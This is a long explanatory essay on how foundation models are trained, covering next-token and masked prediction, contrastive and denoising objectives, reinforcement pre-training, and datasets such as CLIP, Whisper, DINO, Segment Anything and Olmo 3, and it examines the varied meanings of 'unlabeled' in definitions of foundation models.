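For each input, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each input contains the actual earlier words, even if the network predicted different ones. If the network gave "train" the highest probability in the first row, the second row still begins "The ferry". *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing, calls this practice teacher forcing.

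The training program then calculates the loss, a single number that measures how bad the predictions were:

**L = (1/T) × Σ −log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)**

Here T is the number of predictions, x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far, p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the network gave "leaves" a probability of 0.5 and "nine" a probability of 0.05. The losses are −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 and −log 0.05 ≈ 3.00, and their average is about 1.84. If the network gives the correct token a probability of 1, the loss is zero. The training program adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss, for instance by raising the probability of "nine" to 0.1, which reduces the loss on that word to 2.30.

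"The ferry leaves at noon" would be an equally good sentence, but giving probability to "noon" doesn't lower the loss here because the next word in the text is "nine". Over many texts, the average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If "nine" follows in 30 percent of similar passages, the best probability for it is 0.3.

### Masked words, matched views and added noise

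To train BERT, a program hides some of the words in a passage, as in "The ferry ___ at nine tomorrow", and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. The loss is again −log p of the correct word, but only hidden positions count. Stack Overflow's *How self-supervised language revolutionized natural language processing and gen AI* (2025) puts the hidden share at about 10 percent of tokens. One pass through a passage therefore yields far fewer targets than next-token prediction, in which almost every token is a target.

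Hidden parts of an image are harder to predict this way, because a network can give a probability to every word in a vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible patch of an image. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Ishan Misra, describes this problem and methods that avoid it by comparing images. A program makes two altered copies of one photograph, perhaps by cropping one and changing the colors of the other. Two networks with the same parameters each turn one copy into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. If the embeddings are (0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.7), the squared distance between them is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and training reduces it. The correct answer, that the copies match, comes from how the program made them.

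The network could reach a distance of zero without learning anything, by producing the same embedding for every photograph. Researchers call this collapse. Contrastive methods prevent it by also pushing apart the embeddings of different photographs. Other methods use only matching pairs and prevent collapse by other means, such as making the two networks slightly different. Meta used a method of the second kind to pretrain SEER, an image model, on a billion unlabeled Instagram pictures. After fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels, SEER classified 84.2 percent of test images correctly.

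Many image generators learn by removing noise. A program adds random noise to a picture, and the network estimates what was added. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.60 and the program adds 0.25, the network receives 0.85 and its target is 0.25. An estimate of 0.20 has a squared error of 0.0025, and the loss is the average over all pixels. Once the network has trained on noise ranging from faint to overwhelming, it can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a picture appears. A text-to-image generator also takes a caption as input, but its target is still the noise. LeCun and Misra trace the idea of restoring corrupted data to the 1980s and count masked-word prediction as an instance, since hiding a word is one way to corrupt a sentence.

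### Supervised or unsupervised?

Like the car detector in the first section, each of these methods has an input, a correct answer and an error. They are supervised in that respect, but unsupervised in the sense that no person supplies the answers.

The 2018 paper on GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the series, shows how close the two are. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, call their first stage "unsupervised pre-training" and their second "supervised fine-tuning". In the first stage they maximize the sum of

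**log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)**

over a collection of books, where uᵢ is a token and the others are the k tokens before it. In the second they maximize the sum of

**log P(y | x₁, …, xₘ)**

over labeled passages, where x₁ to xₘ are the tokens of a passage and y is its label. Both expressions are the log-probability of a correct answer given some text. The token uᵢ was already in the book, whereas someone had to add y to the passage.

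Other kinds of unsupervised learning have no correct answer to check the output against. For example, an online shop might use a program to find products that customers often buy together. Bergmann's *What is self-supervised learning?* uses this example to distinguish self-supervision from other unsupervised learning, though it still classifies self-supervision as a subset of unsupervised learning.

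LeCun did much to replace the term "unsupervised" with "self-supervised". In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of it, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) reported that he changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised" on his slide of the cake in February 2019. That April he called "unsupervised" a "loaded and confusing term". By 2021 he and Misra were calling it "ill-defined and misleading", because it suggests that the learning involves no supervision. They argued that self-supervised learning uses far more feedback than supervised learning does. A simple count supports this, since a labeled photograph provides one answer to learn from, while a passage of 1,000 words can provide 999.

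OpenAI still used the older name in 2019, when it titled the GPT-2 paper *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Both descriptions are still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes next-token prediction as learning "without explicit labels" and then describes each token as a label for the tokens before it. The two statements are compatible if an explicit label is one that somebody added.

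*The illusion of unsupervised learning* (2020), a blog post, argues that data are themselves a form of supervision, so all machine learning is supervised and the usual categories have little value. The GPT-1 formulas partly support this, because the mathematics is the same whoever supplies the training targets. But the categories also show who has to supply them, which determines how much training data a developer can afford. A definition can avoid the dispute by stating where the targets come from.

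### From predicting text to general ability

It isn't obvious why practice at predicting the next word should produce a model that can translate or answer questions. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, gave an explanation that depends on four premises:

1. Varied text contains examples of many tasks.
2. Predicting those examples well requires the ability to do the tasks.
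3. Training a large enough network to predict text produces that ability.
4. A user can call on the ability through a prompt.

The first premise is well supported. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected about 8 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Some contain a French remark followed by its English translation, although nobody wrote them as language lessons. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter adds that web text contains questions with answers and documents with summaries. But other collections of text may lack this variety. Most earlier language models learned from a single kind of text, such as news or fiction, and GPT-1 learned from about 7,000 unpublished books.

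The second premise is true of a perfect predictor. A translation exercise can be written as one sequence containing an instruction, an English sentence and its French equivalent. Supervised training scores only the predictions of the French words, while next-token prediction scores the whole sequence. Radford and colleagues point out that a network with the lowest possible loss on the whole sequence must also have the lowest possible loss on the French part, which means it must translate as well as the data allow.

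Real networks fall short of that minimum, and a rare task has little effect on the average loss. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication problem. If a network learned to multiply and its loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0, its average loss would fall by only 0.000005. Learning common phrases reduces the average far more. Low average loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has a particular uncommon skill.

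A model that predicted text perfectly would still reproduce people's mistakes. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) mathematically connects the accuracy of token prediction to the plausibility of generated text. The paper defines a token as plausible if it has any chance of coming next in real text. The tokens in a common misconception meet this definition, so the result is more direct evidence that a model's text will be fluent than that its answers will be correct.

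Only experiments can settle the third premise, which Radford and colleagues called speculation. They tested GPT-2 on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, without training it on any of the more than 127,000 available examples. It scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of the four comparison systems. Scores across several tasks also rose with model size. Preliminary experiments had found that models learned tasks much more slowly this way than with explicit supervision, which helps explain why the method needs so much text. GPT-3 later strengthened the case by performing many more tasks from prompts. Current chatbots are less direct evidence because post-training also contributes to their abilities.

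As for the fourth premise, a model may have an ability that a prompt fails to bring out. In one test, GPT-2 had to supply the last word of a passage. It got 52.66 percent right, and most of its errors were words that could come next but could not end the sentence. Filtering out common function words raised accuracy to 63.24 percent without changing the model's parameters, so part of the failure was that the prompt had not conveyed the task. GPT-1 had needed separate fine-tuning on labeled examples for each task, and developers now use post-training to make models follow instructions.

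The argument may also be specific to text. LeCun (2025) contends in lecture slides that generative prediction works for discrete data such as words but not for images and video. He argues that the world is only partly predictable, yet a generative model has to predict every detail. Image generators produce convincing pictures, so his objection is more persuasive about learning how scenes work than about drawing them. He proposes predicting an abstract representation of what comes next, which leaves out unpredictable details. This method is also self-supervised, so he still accepts that the targets should come from the data.

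### Generality without self-supervision, and the reverse

A self-supervised model can be narrow. IEEE's overview *Foundation models* notes that developers apply the same training pattern to protein sequences, weather measurements and materials data. A protein model can use the loss given above, with amino acids as its tokens. It may become very good at predicting the next amino acid, but it can't translate a sentence, because its vocabulary and training data contain no words.

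The weather model from the first section could also be self-supervised. If it learns to predict tomorrow's measurements from today's, its targets come from its own data. But forecasting is both its training task and its only use. A language model's next-word predictions are seldom useful in themselves, and the model is valuable for the other skills it develops by learning to make them. Weather records don't contain examples of translation or programming, so the first premise of the generality argument is false for them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI partly by self-supervision but acknowledges that some self-supervised systems are built for specific tasks.

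Generality does not, in principle, require self-supervision. Suppose OpenAI had hidden every next word in GPT-2's training text and paid people to fill in the gaps, and they had always chosen the original word. The targets would have been identical, so the losses, the adjustments and the finished model would have been too. GPT-2 would have been just as general, even though people had supplied its labels.

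In practice, people could not supply that many targets. One person supplying a target every second without a break would need about 570,000 years to cover the 18 trillion training tokens in the European Commission's example from the first section. Combining existing labeled datasets doesn't provide enough examples either. Radford and colleagues noted that the two most ambitious attempts to train one language system on many tasks had used 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective. They counted each combination as one example of a task, and machine-learning systems at the time needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalize well.

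Answers can come from computer programs as well as from people and natural data. TabPFN, the model for tables in the previous section, learned from computer-generated problems and answers, though it works only on tables. Its developers had to design a program that produces varied problems, which is much harder for language than for columns of numbers. Existing text already has that variety, so developers of general language models rely on self-supervision.

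### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Developers have usually saved reinforcement learning for post-training, but since 2025 several research groups have tried applying it to pretraining text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model write out its reasoning before each prediction. The model made eight attempts at a given position in the text. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its prediction matched what came next and 0 if it didn't, and training made the successful reasoning more likely. On the hardest tokens, the trained model reached 23.75 percent accuracy, compared with 20.43 percent for the starting model using ordinary prediction.

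The choice of objective made a large difference even with the same text. When Dong and colleagues continued ordinary next-token training on their data, the model's score on 200 reasoning questions fell from 51.2 to 10.7. Their reinforcement learning method raised the score from 51.2 to 56.3. But they began with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, and their data came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can improve a trained model, but not that the method could replace ordinary pretraining on broad text.

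Researchers at NVIDIA and three universities used a more graded reward. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, calculate it as

**r = log p(next token | earlier tokens, reasoning) − log p(next token | earlier tokens)**

The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the next token without the reasoning. If the reasoning raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. This reward replaces the standard next-token loss during the RLP stage.

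Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested the method on a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its average score on mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary further pretraining on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9. RLP uses extra computing power to write out reasoning, but they report that it kept its advantage when the ordinary method received 35 times as much data to compensate. Its lead over ordinary pretraining narrowed from 5.2 points to 2.6 once both models had received the same post-training, although they write that the gains "compound" after this stage.

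These methods don't fit a classification that treats self-supervised learning and reinforcement learning as mutually exclusive. The training program rewards the model, but it bases the rewards on the text itself. According to *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026), the rewards in both methods, and in a third called RLPT, ultimately derive from predicting the pretraining text. A definition that requires self-supervision could therefore cover a model trained entirely in this way, while one that requires the next-token loss would exclude it. For now the difference affects few models, since next-token prediction "remains the dominant objective", according to *LoopRPT* (2026), a paper on reinforcement pre-training.

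## IBM's definition and the meanings of "unlabeled"

The Stanford definition mentions a training method, self-supervision, while IBM defines the same class of models by their data. IBM Research's *What are foundation models?*, an undated introduction, describes models "trained on a broad set of unlabeled data" that people can use for different tasks "with minimal fine-tuning".

Both definitions require broad data and a range of tasks. IBM Research leaves out scale and adds a limit on fine-tuning, which brings its definition closer to the strong sense. The larger difference concerns labels. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that developers "generally" use self-supervision, so a model trained in another way can still qualify. IBM Research doesn't qualify its requirement for unlabeled data. Read literally, its definition excludes any model that learned from labeled data, even if the data is broad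 and the model has many uses.

### From a usual method to a kind of data

Part of the argument for IBM's wording comes from Stanford, where Bommasani and colleagues describe self-supervised tasks as "only depending on unlabeled data". If every foundation model learned by self-supervision, they would all need only unlabeled data, and the two definitions would match. But training on unlabeled data is only typical of foundation models, and IBM's wording makes it a requirement.

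Each organization also gives an example that is hard to reconcile with the requirement. Stanford's examples include CLIP, and IBM Research's include DALL-E 2, an image generator. OpenAI trained both on pictures paired with text, and whether such pictures are unlabeled depends on what counts as a label.

Scholars have made the same change. The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* first reports Stanford's definition with self-supervision as typical. It then lists self-supervision as one of three distinguishing features and explains it as learning "directly from raw, unlabeled data". In 2022, Schneider had kept the qualification, writing "typically unlabeled data".

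IBM's descriptions variously suggest that unlabeled data are required, usual or merely possible for foundation models. An IBM Research topic page repeats the phrase "a broad set of unlabeled data". Caballar and Stryker's 2024 explainer for IBM, also titled *What are foundation models?*, opens with a definition that mentions only "vast, immense datasets", but later describes the data as "unlabeled, unstructured" and self-supervised training as typical. IBM's *How foundation models and data stores unlock the business potential* says a foundation model "can be trained on large quantities of unlabeled data". Bergmann, also writing for IBM, explains that self-supervised models "generate implicit labels" from their data, in which case the data have labels by the time the training program scores a prediction.

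NASA and Nvidia use similar wording. NASA's *Foundation Models* describes very large models "trained on broad, unlabeled data" that "can use techniques such as self-supervision", so the definition requires unlabeled data but not self-supervision. A NASA article on scientific data instead defines the models by self-supervised learning and mentions labels only to explain that developers no longer need large labeled datasets. The subtitle of Nvidia's *What Are Foundation Models?* (2023) uses the phrase "trained on massive unlabeled datasets", while the definition in the text has a qualified phrase, "generally with unsupervised learning". Some national legal definitions also mention unlabeled data, so the choice of words can affect companies' duties.

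### Six meanings

All these writers may be using "unlabeled" correctly, because the word has at least six meanings. Take a photograph of a parked car. Calling it unlabeled could mean any of the following:

- Nobody annotated the photograph for this training. A newspaper may still have captioned it for its readers.
- The training target comes from the photograph itself. For example, a program hides one corner and the network fills it in.
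- No human description accompanies the photograph. It has no caption, keyword or category. For a recording, the equivalent is having no transcript or translation.
- A label exists, but training ignores it. Someone once marked the photograph "car", and the training program never reads the mark.
- The photograph has no label for the later task. It may be marked "car", but a company wants a model that reads license plates, and nobody has typed out the plate number.
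- The photograph is new, and a trained model has not yet classified it.

IBM's article on data stores uses "unlabeled" in two senses in consecutive paragraphs. It first applies the word to the data that train a foundation model. It then says that a traditional model learns from labeled images of cars so that it can recognize cars "in unlabeled images", meaning new photographs. The second sense does not describe the training data, so even the car detector from the first section, whose developer paid for every label, works on "unlabeled" photographs.

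The US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws a simpler distinction in its glossary entry on self-supervised learning, between "implicit labels", which a program infers from the data, and "explicit, human-created labels". This separates the next word of a sentence, which a model can learn to predict, from the label "car" that an annotator gives an image. It leaves the status of a newspaper caption unclear, because the caption is explicit and human-created but nobody wrote it to train a model. It also doesn't cover an outline that a computer program drew around the car. Developers have used captions and machine-made outlines to train some of the best-known image models.

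### Web text and translations

Web text is the easiest kind of training data to call unlabeled. Nobody annotated GPT-2's 8 million documents for its training, and the targets came from the text itself. Reddit users' upvotes influenced which pages OpenAI collected, but GPT-2 was not trained to predict the upvotes.

Suppose a developer extracts passages in which an English translation follows a French sentence, then makes the French sentence the input and the English one the target. The words are the same and nobody has annotated them, but the target no longer comes from the input. A translator supplied it separately, just as an annotator supplies the label "car". If the developer rejoins the sentences and trains a network to predict each next token, the targets again come from the text itself.

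Whether data contain their own targets therefore depends partly on how the developer divides them into inputs and targets. A definition that refers only to "unlabeled data" leaves out this choice.

### Captions in CLIP

OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the company collected about 400 million pairs of images and text from the web. It searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query, to limit how much common subjects outnumbered rare ones. The text could be a caption, a title or a short description.

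OpenAI's *CLIP* describes a training task in which the model receives an image and 32,768 snippets of text and has to pick the snippet that accompanied the image on the web. One network turns the image into an embedding, and another does the same for each snippet. The closer a snippet's embedding is to the image's, the higher the probability the model assigns to that snippet. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct snippet. Random guessing gives p = 1/32,768 and a loss of about 10.4. If training raises p to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69.

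The wrong answers are the other 32,767 snippets, which come from other images, so nobody has to write them. Nor does anyone check that they are wrong. If two pictures in the sample both show dogs and one has the caption "my dog", the program counts that caption as a wrong answer for the other picture.

Once CLIP is trained, a user can sort photographs by comparing each one with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". On ImageNet, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labeled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

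The captions clearly function as labels here, and OpenAI calls them "natural language supervision". *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* calls them a "weak and noisy form of supervision", since a caption may be vague or irrelevant. The training could arguably be called self-supervised, because if an image and its caption form one item, the match between them is already in the data, like the next word of a sentence. But the images alone would not have been enough, so a company that described CLIP as trained on "unlabeled images" would be leaving out the captions.

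CLIP is now an old model, but its successors still learn from paired data. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) reports that SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, both from 2025, trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. OpenAI never released CLIP's dataset, so outside researchers have mostly used open collections such as LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion pairs.

### Transcripts in Whisper

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports training Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, on 680,000 hours of "labeled audio data". The team collected recordings that already had transcripts on the internet and cut them into 30-second segments. The input is the sound, and the target is the matching piece of transcript. Whisper predicts the transcript one token at a time, as a language model would, but the targets come from outside the recording.

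The dataset includes 117,000 hours of speech in 96 languages other than English, and 125,000 hours of non-English speech paired with English translations. OpenAI found these translations with a program that detected the spoken language. If that language differed from the transcript's, OpenAI did not use the pair as an example of transcription, but kept it as an example of translation if the transcript was in English.

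OpenAI did not pay people to transcribe the recordings, but it tried to exclude transcripts produced by machines. Many transcripts on the web come from older speech recognizers, and a model trained on them can learn to imitate their output. Radford, Kim and colleagues removed transcripts with signs of machine origin, such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. They also trained an early version of Whisper, used its error rates to find suspicious sources, and inspected those sources by hand.

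Many transcripts also included the speaker's name, which is rarely audible in a 30-second clip. As a result, Whisper learned during development to predict speakers' names, and its predictions were nearly always wrong. Labels made specifically for training might have avoided this problem. OpenAI corrected it by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speaker names.

Speech researchers normally use "unlabeled" for recordings without transcripts. Earlier projects had trained models on as much as 1,000,000 hours of such recordings. These models represented speech well but needed fine-tuning on transcripts before they could turn it into text. Whisper did not need fine-tuning because its original training data included transcripts. In this field, calling Whisper's data unlabeled would hide the main difference between the two methods.

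"Weak supervision" in the paper's title refers to the quality of the labels. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that the supervision is weak because nobody guarantees that the transcripts are accurate.

### ImageNet without its labels

Facebook's developers pretrained DINO, a 2021 image model, on photographs from ImageNet but chose not to use their labels. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes this as training "without labels". OpenAI reports that more than 25,000 workers annotated the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images in 22,000 categories. Researchers usually train on a subset of 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories.

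Like the image-matching methods in the previous section, theirs compares altered pieces of one photograph. It uses two networks of the same design, called the student and the teacher. The teacher receives only large pieces, while the student also receives small ones, so the student might receive a wheel while the teacher receives most of the car. Each network assigns probabilities to a set of unnamed outputs, and training adjusts the student so that its probabilities match the teacher's.

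Nobody trains the teacher separately. After each step, a program moves its parameters slightly toward the student's:

**θₜ ← λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ**

Here θₜ stands for the teacher's parameters, θₛ for the student's, and λ starts at 0.996 and rises toward 1. When λ is 0.996, a parameter that is 1.000 in the teacher and 2.000 in the student becomes 1.004 in the teacher. The teacher is a running average of earlier students. This average performs better than the current student throughout training, so it remains a useful target for the student. To prevent the collapse described in the previous section, the program also adjusts the teacher's outputs so that no single one dominates and they don't all become equal.

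To test the result, Caron and colleagues froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings. With a small version of the network, the classifier correctly identified 77.0 percent of ImageNet's test images, compared with 79.8 percent for a network of the same design trained on labels from the start. DINO's pretraining used no labels, but the classifier needed ImageNet's labels to learn the names of the image categories.

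People also influenced DINO's training by assembling ImageNet. For DINO's successor, DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion public Instagram images. A program grouped similar images and drew a balanced sample of 1.689 billion. The developers then added several public datasets and images that resembled those in existing research datasets. ImageNet's 1,000-category subset supplied 10 percent of the training batches. The selection of images can matter considerably. In a shorter trial, a model trained on this mixture scored 87.0 on iNaturalist 2021, a test of recognizing species, compared with 70.1 for a model trained on the raw pool. Neither DINO nor DINOv3 used labels in pretraining, but their developers could still draw on earlier annotators' work by choosing images from datasets those annotators had built.

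### Machine-made outlines in Segment Anything

Segment Anything, a model Meta released in 2023, finds the outline of an object when a user clicks on it. The web has plenty of image captions but few object outlines, so Meta had to produce its own. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages in that process.

Professional annotators first clicked on objects in a browser tool. An early version of the model proposed an outline for each, and the annotators corrected it. They produced 4.3 million outlines on 120,000 images. As Meta retrained the model on their work, the average time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14. Next, a program filled in the outlines it detected with high confidence, and the annotators added the objects it had missed. This produced another 5.9 million outlines on 180,000 images.

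In the last stage, the model outlined objects without annotators, using a grid of 1,024 points on each photograph. A program kept the stable outlines with high confidence scores. This produced 1.1 billion outlines on 11 million licensed photographs. Drawing them by hand at 14 seconds each would have taken one person about 490 years of nonstop work.

Over 99 percent of the outlines were fully automatic, and the finished model trained only on these. Their quality was high. When annotators corrected the outlines on 500 images, 94 percent of the originals overlapped their corrected versions by more than 90 percent. Adding the outlines from the two earlier stages would have improved the model's score by only about half a point.

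Calling the final training set unlabeled would be odd, even though no person drew its outlines, because Meta made every outline specifically to serve as a target. A network also produced DINO's targets, so machine production alone doesn't determine whether data is unlabeled. But the two networks learned to produce their targets differently. DINO's teacher was an average of students that had never used a label, whereas Meta's model had learned from millions of outlines that people drew or corrected.

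Mintun and colleagues noted that their work departed from Stanford's emphasis on self-supervision. Their model started from a network pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images, but they attributed "the vast majority of its capabilities" to supervised training. They said their work otherwise fit the Stanford definition well, but noted that outlining objects is only a fraction of computer vision.

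The current version can find every object that matches a phrase such as "yellow school bus". *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) reports a training set with 4 million different phrases and 52 million outlines, checked by people and AI models. A second set has 1.4 billion outlines made without human involvement. Meta built the AI checkers by fine-tuning Llama 3.2, a language model, on people's decisions to accept or reject outlines, so human judgment still influences labels that no person has seen.

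### The datasets compared

The table shows whether each dataset is unlabeled under each of the five meanings that concern training. The "later task" is question answering for web text, image classification for CLIP and DINO, and the model's own training task for the others.

| Training data | Size | Nobody annotated it for this training | Target comes from the input | No human description attached | Labels exist but training ignores them | No labels for the later task |
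|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (GPT-2) | 8 million documents | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Mostly |
| Translated pairs (part of Whisper's data) | 125,000 hours | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Images with web captions (CLIP) | 400 million pairs | Yes | Only if a pair counts as one input | No | No | Partly |
| Recordings with transcripts (Whisper) | 680,000 hours in all | Yes | No | No | No | No |
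| ImageNet photographs (DINO) | 1.28 million images | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outlined photographs (Segment Anything) | 11 million images, 1.1 billion outlines | Only in that no person drew the final outlines | No | Yes | No | No |

Web text gets "mostly" twice because some pages contain summaries or questions with answers. CLIP gets "partly" because its captions often name the object in the picture, even though OpenAI used no labels from the test datasets. DINO gets "yes" in the first column because ImageNet's workers annotated the photographs for earlier research, not for DINO. A reader who thinks "nobody annotated it" also rules out annotation for earlier research would answer "no".

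Each of the six datasets is unlabeled in at least one sense, but none is unlabeled in every sense. The sense in the first column, "nobody annotated it for this training," fits the most datasets, so it is the most charitable reading of IBM's definition. It also depends least on the data itself. Under this reading, the same collection of captioned photographs would be unlabeled if a company had found the captions, but not if it had paid for them.

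The word "unlabeled" easily fits some data, such as the satellite images used to pretrain Prithvi, a model that NASA and IBM released in 2023. According to NASA, Prithvi learns by filling in masked information. Its targets are parts of the images, so pretraining needs no captions or categories. IBM's and NASA's definitions describe Prithvi well, even though they fit CLIP badly.

### What the word gets right

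The best defense of "unlabeled" is that developers avoid the time and expense of describing each item by hand, as Nvidia explains. CLIP learned from almost 30 times as many images as ImageNet contains, without a comparable team of annotators. Whisper was trained on about 130 times as much transcribed speech as a 5,140-hour collection that combined seven existing datasets.

IBM Research also reports that its Watson software could learn to judge the sentiment of text in a new language from a few thousand labeled sentences, 100 times fewer than earlier models needed. Watson covered 12 languages in its first seven years and reached 25 about a year after adopting foundation models. But these labels were used to adapt the models, so the reduction shows that pretraining reduces the work needed for each later task. That can also happen when the pretraining data are labeled, as they were for the ImageNet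 classifiers of the early 2010s.

The absence of descriptions matters most in science. Siméoni and colleagues point out that images in fields such as astronomy and the microscopic study of tissue often lack captions or similar information. A laboratory with a million undescribed tissue images can use DINO's method but not CLIP's. The word "unlabeled" is useful to this laboratory if it means that the images have no descriptions.

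"Unlabeled" works less well as a general condition for foundation models. It suggests that people contributed little, but in announcing CLIP, OpenAI thanked the "millions of people" who helped create its data. They wrote the captions, even though OpenAI didn't have to hire them. The condition would also exclude Segment Anything, because Meta paid annotators, although other developers can build the model into many products. Excluding it for having labels would make the definition depend on how the developer obtained its targets, even if people could use the finished model in exactly the same ways. The defense therefore justifies mentioning annotation when describing how developers usually train these models, but not requiring its absence.

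### More exact wording

A writer who knows which meaning is intended can usually replace "unlabeled" with a few plain words:

| Intended meaning | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Nobody annotated the data for this training | "data that nobody annotated to train this model" |
| The target comes from the input | "data from which a program takes the training targets" |
| No human description accompanies the data | "images without captions or other human descriptions" |
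| Labels exist but training ignores them | "labeled images, used without their labels" |
| The data have no labels for the later task | "images without labels for reading license plates" |
| A trained model has not yet processed the input | "new images" |

Computer-vision researchers have shorter terms for some of these differences. Siméoni and colleagues call Segment Anything fully supervised, CLIP weakly supervised and DINOv2 self-supervised. These terms work well among specialists, but a general reader may not guess that "weakly supervised" can mean training with hundreds of millions of captions.

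IBM's definition could be rewritten as follows:

> A foundation model is a model that developers pretrain on broad data, generally without having it annotated for that purpose, and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

This version keeps the point about cost and restores the word "generally". It accurately describes the training of GPT-2, CLIP, Whisper and DINO, and it doesn't exclude Segment Anything just because Meta hired annotators. Whether that model qualifies then depends on the breadth of its data and the range of its tasks.

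Making the requirement strict would mean deleting "generally" and deciding which machine-made labels to allow. One possible wording is "without training targets produced for that purpose by people or by models trained on people's annotations". This would exclude Segment Anything but admit CLIP, whose captions people wrote for other readers, and DINO, whose teacher never learned from annotations.

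## Labeled data in the training of language models

The word "unlabeled" describes raw web text better than it describes captioned pictures or transcribed speech, so a definition like IBM's should fit language models most easily. But the language models people use have also gone through later stages of training, most of which involve labels of some kind.

Outsiders can rarely check this, because most developers keep their training data secret. But the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, which released Olmo 3 in 2025, published all of its training data. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data for every stage. The table covers Olmo 3 7B Think, a 7-billion-parameter version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

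| Stage | Amount of data | Training target or score | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | The next token | People who wrote web pages, papers and code for other readers |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | The next token | Mostly other models; also web authors and older labeled datasets |
| Long-context training | 50 billion tokens | The next token | The same sources, plus authors of long papers |
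| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 billion tokens in 2.27 million examples | The response to a prompt | Almost entirely other models |
| Preference training | 150,000 pairs of responses | Which response is better | A rule that prefers the larger model's response |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | A score for each response | Programs, reference answers and a judging model |

Other developers order the stages differently. Apertus, an open Swiss model, goes through reinforcement learning before preference training, according to *Represented but misread* (2026), a study that compares open models before and after post-training.

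### Tasks inside ordinary text

About 76 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens come from web pages, 14 percent from academic documents and 7 percent from code. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately excluded collections of question-answer pairs and chat conversations from this stage. Such collections are too small to add much to trillions of tokens, and they affect test scores so strongly that including them would make other sources hard to compare.

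The remaining text still contains tasks, as GPT-2's web pages did. It includes 152 billion tokens from web pages that teach mathematics, where a worked solution often follows a problem.

*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) measured how common such examples were for translation. It studied PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google language model from 2022. PaLM could translate, although its developers had not deliberately trained it on translations.

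The search began with a program that tagged the language of each token and picked out passages containing a run of English and a run of another language. These made up 1.4 percent of the training passages. The researchers read 100 of the English-French ones and found that more than half contained no translation. Some cited foreign titles, for example, and others came from web pages where unrelated texts appeared together. A second program therefore turned every sentence in the bilingual passages into an embedding and looked for pairs of sentences, one in each language, with nearly the same meaning.

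Briakou and colleagues found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences, across 44 languages, in PaLM's training data. At least 0.34 percent of the training passages contained such a pair. The true share may be higher, because the search covered only pairs with English and could not detect translated phrases shorter than a sentence. Some pairs were laid out like a prompt, with one sentence labeled by its language's English name ("French:") or native name ("Français:"). When the researchers used the native names in prompts, PaLM's translations out of English improved by an average of 14 points on chrF, which measures how closely a translation's character sequences match those of a reference translation.

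Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM without the paired translations in its training text to find out whether the pairs mattered. At 1 billion parameters, translation into English from widely used languages fell by 7.4 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of word overlap with a reference translation, or by 5.9 points when the prompt included five examples. At 8 billion parameters, the losses were about 2 to 3 points in several tests. The losses were smaller in the larger model, but nobody repeated the experiment at PaLM's full size. Briakou and colleagues describe the usual training text of language models as "unlabeled corpora", although they had found millions of sentences in it paired with their translations.

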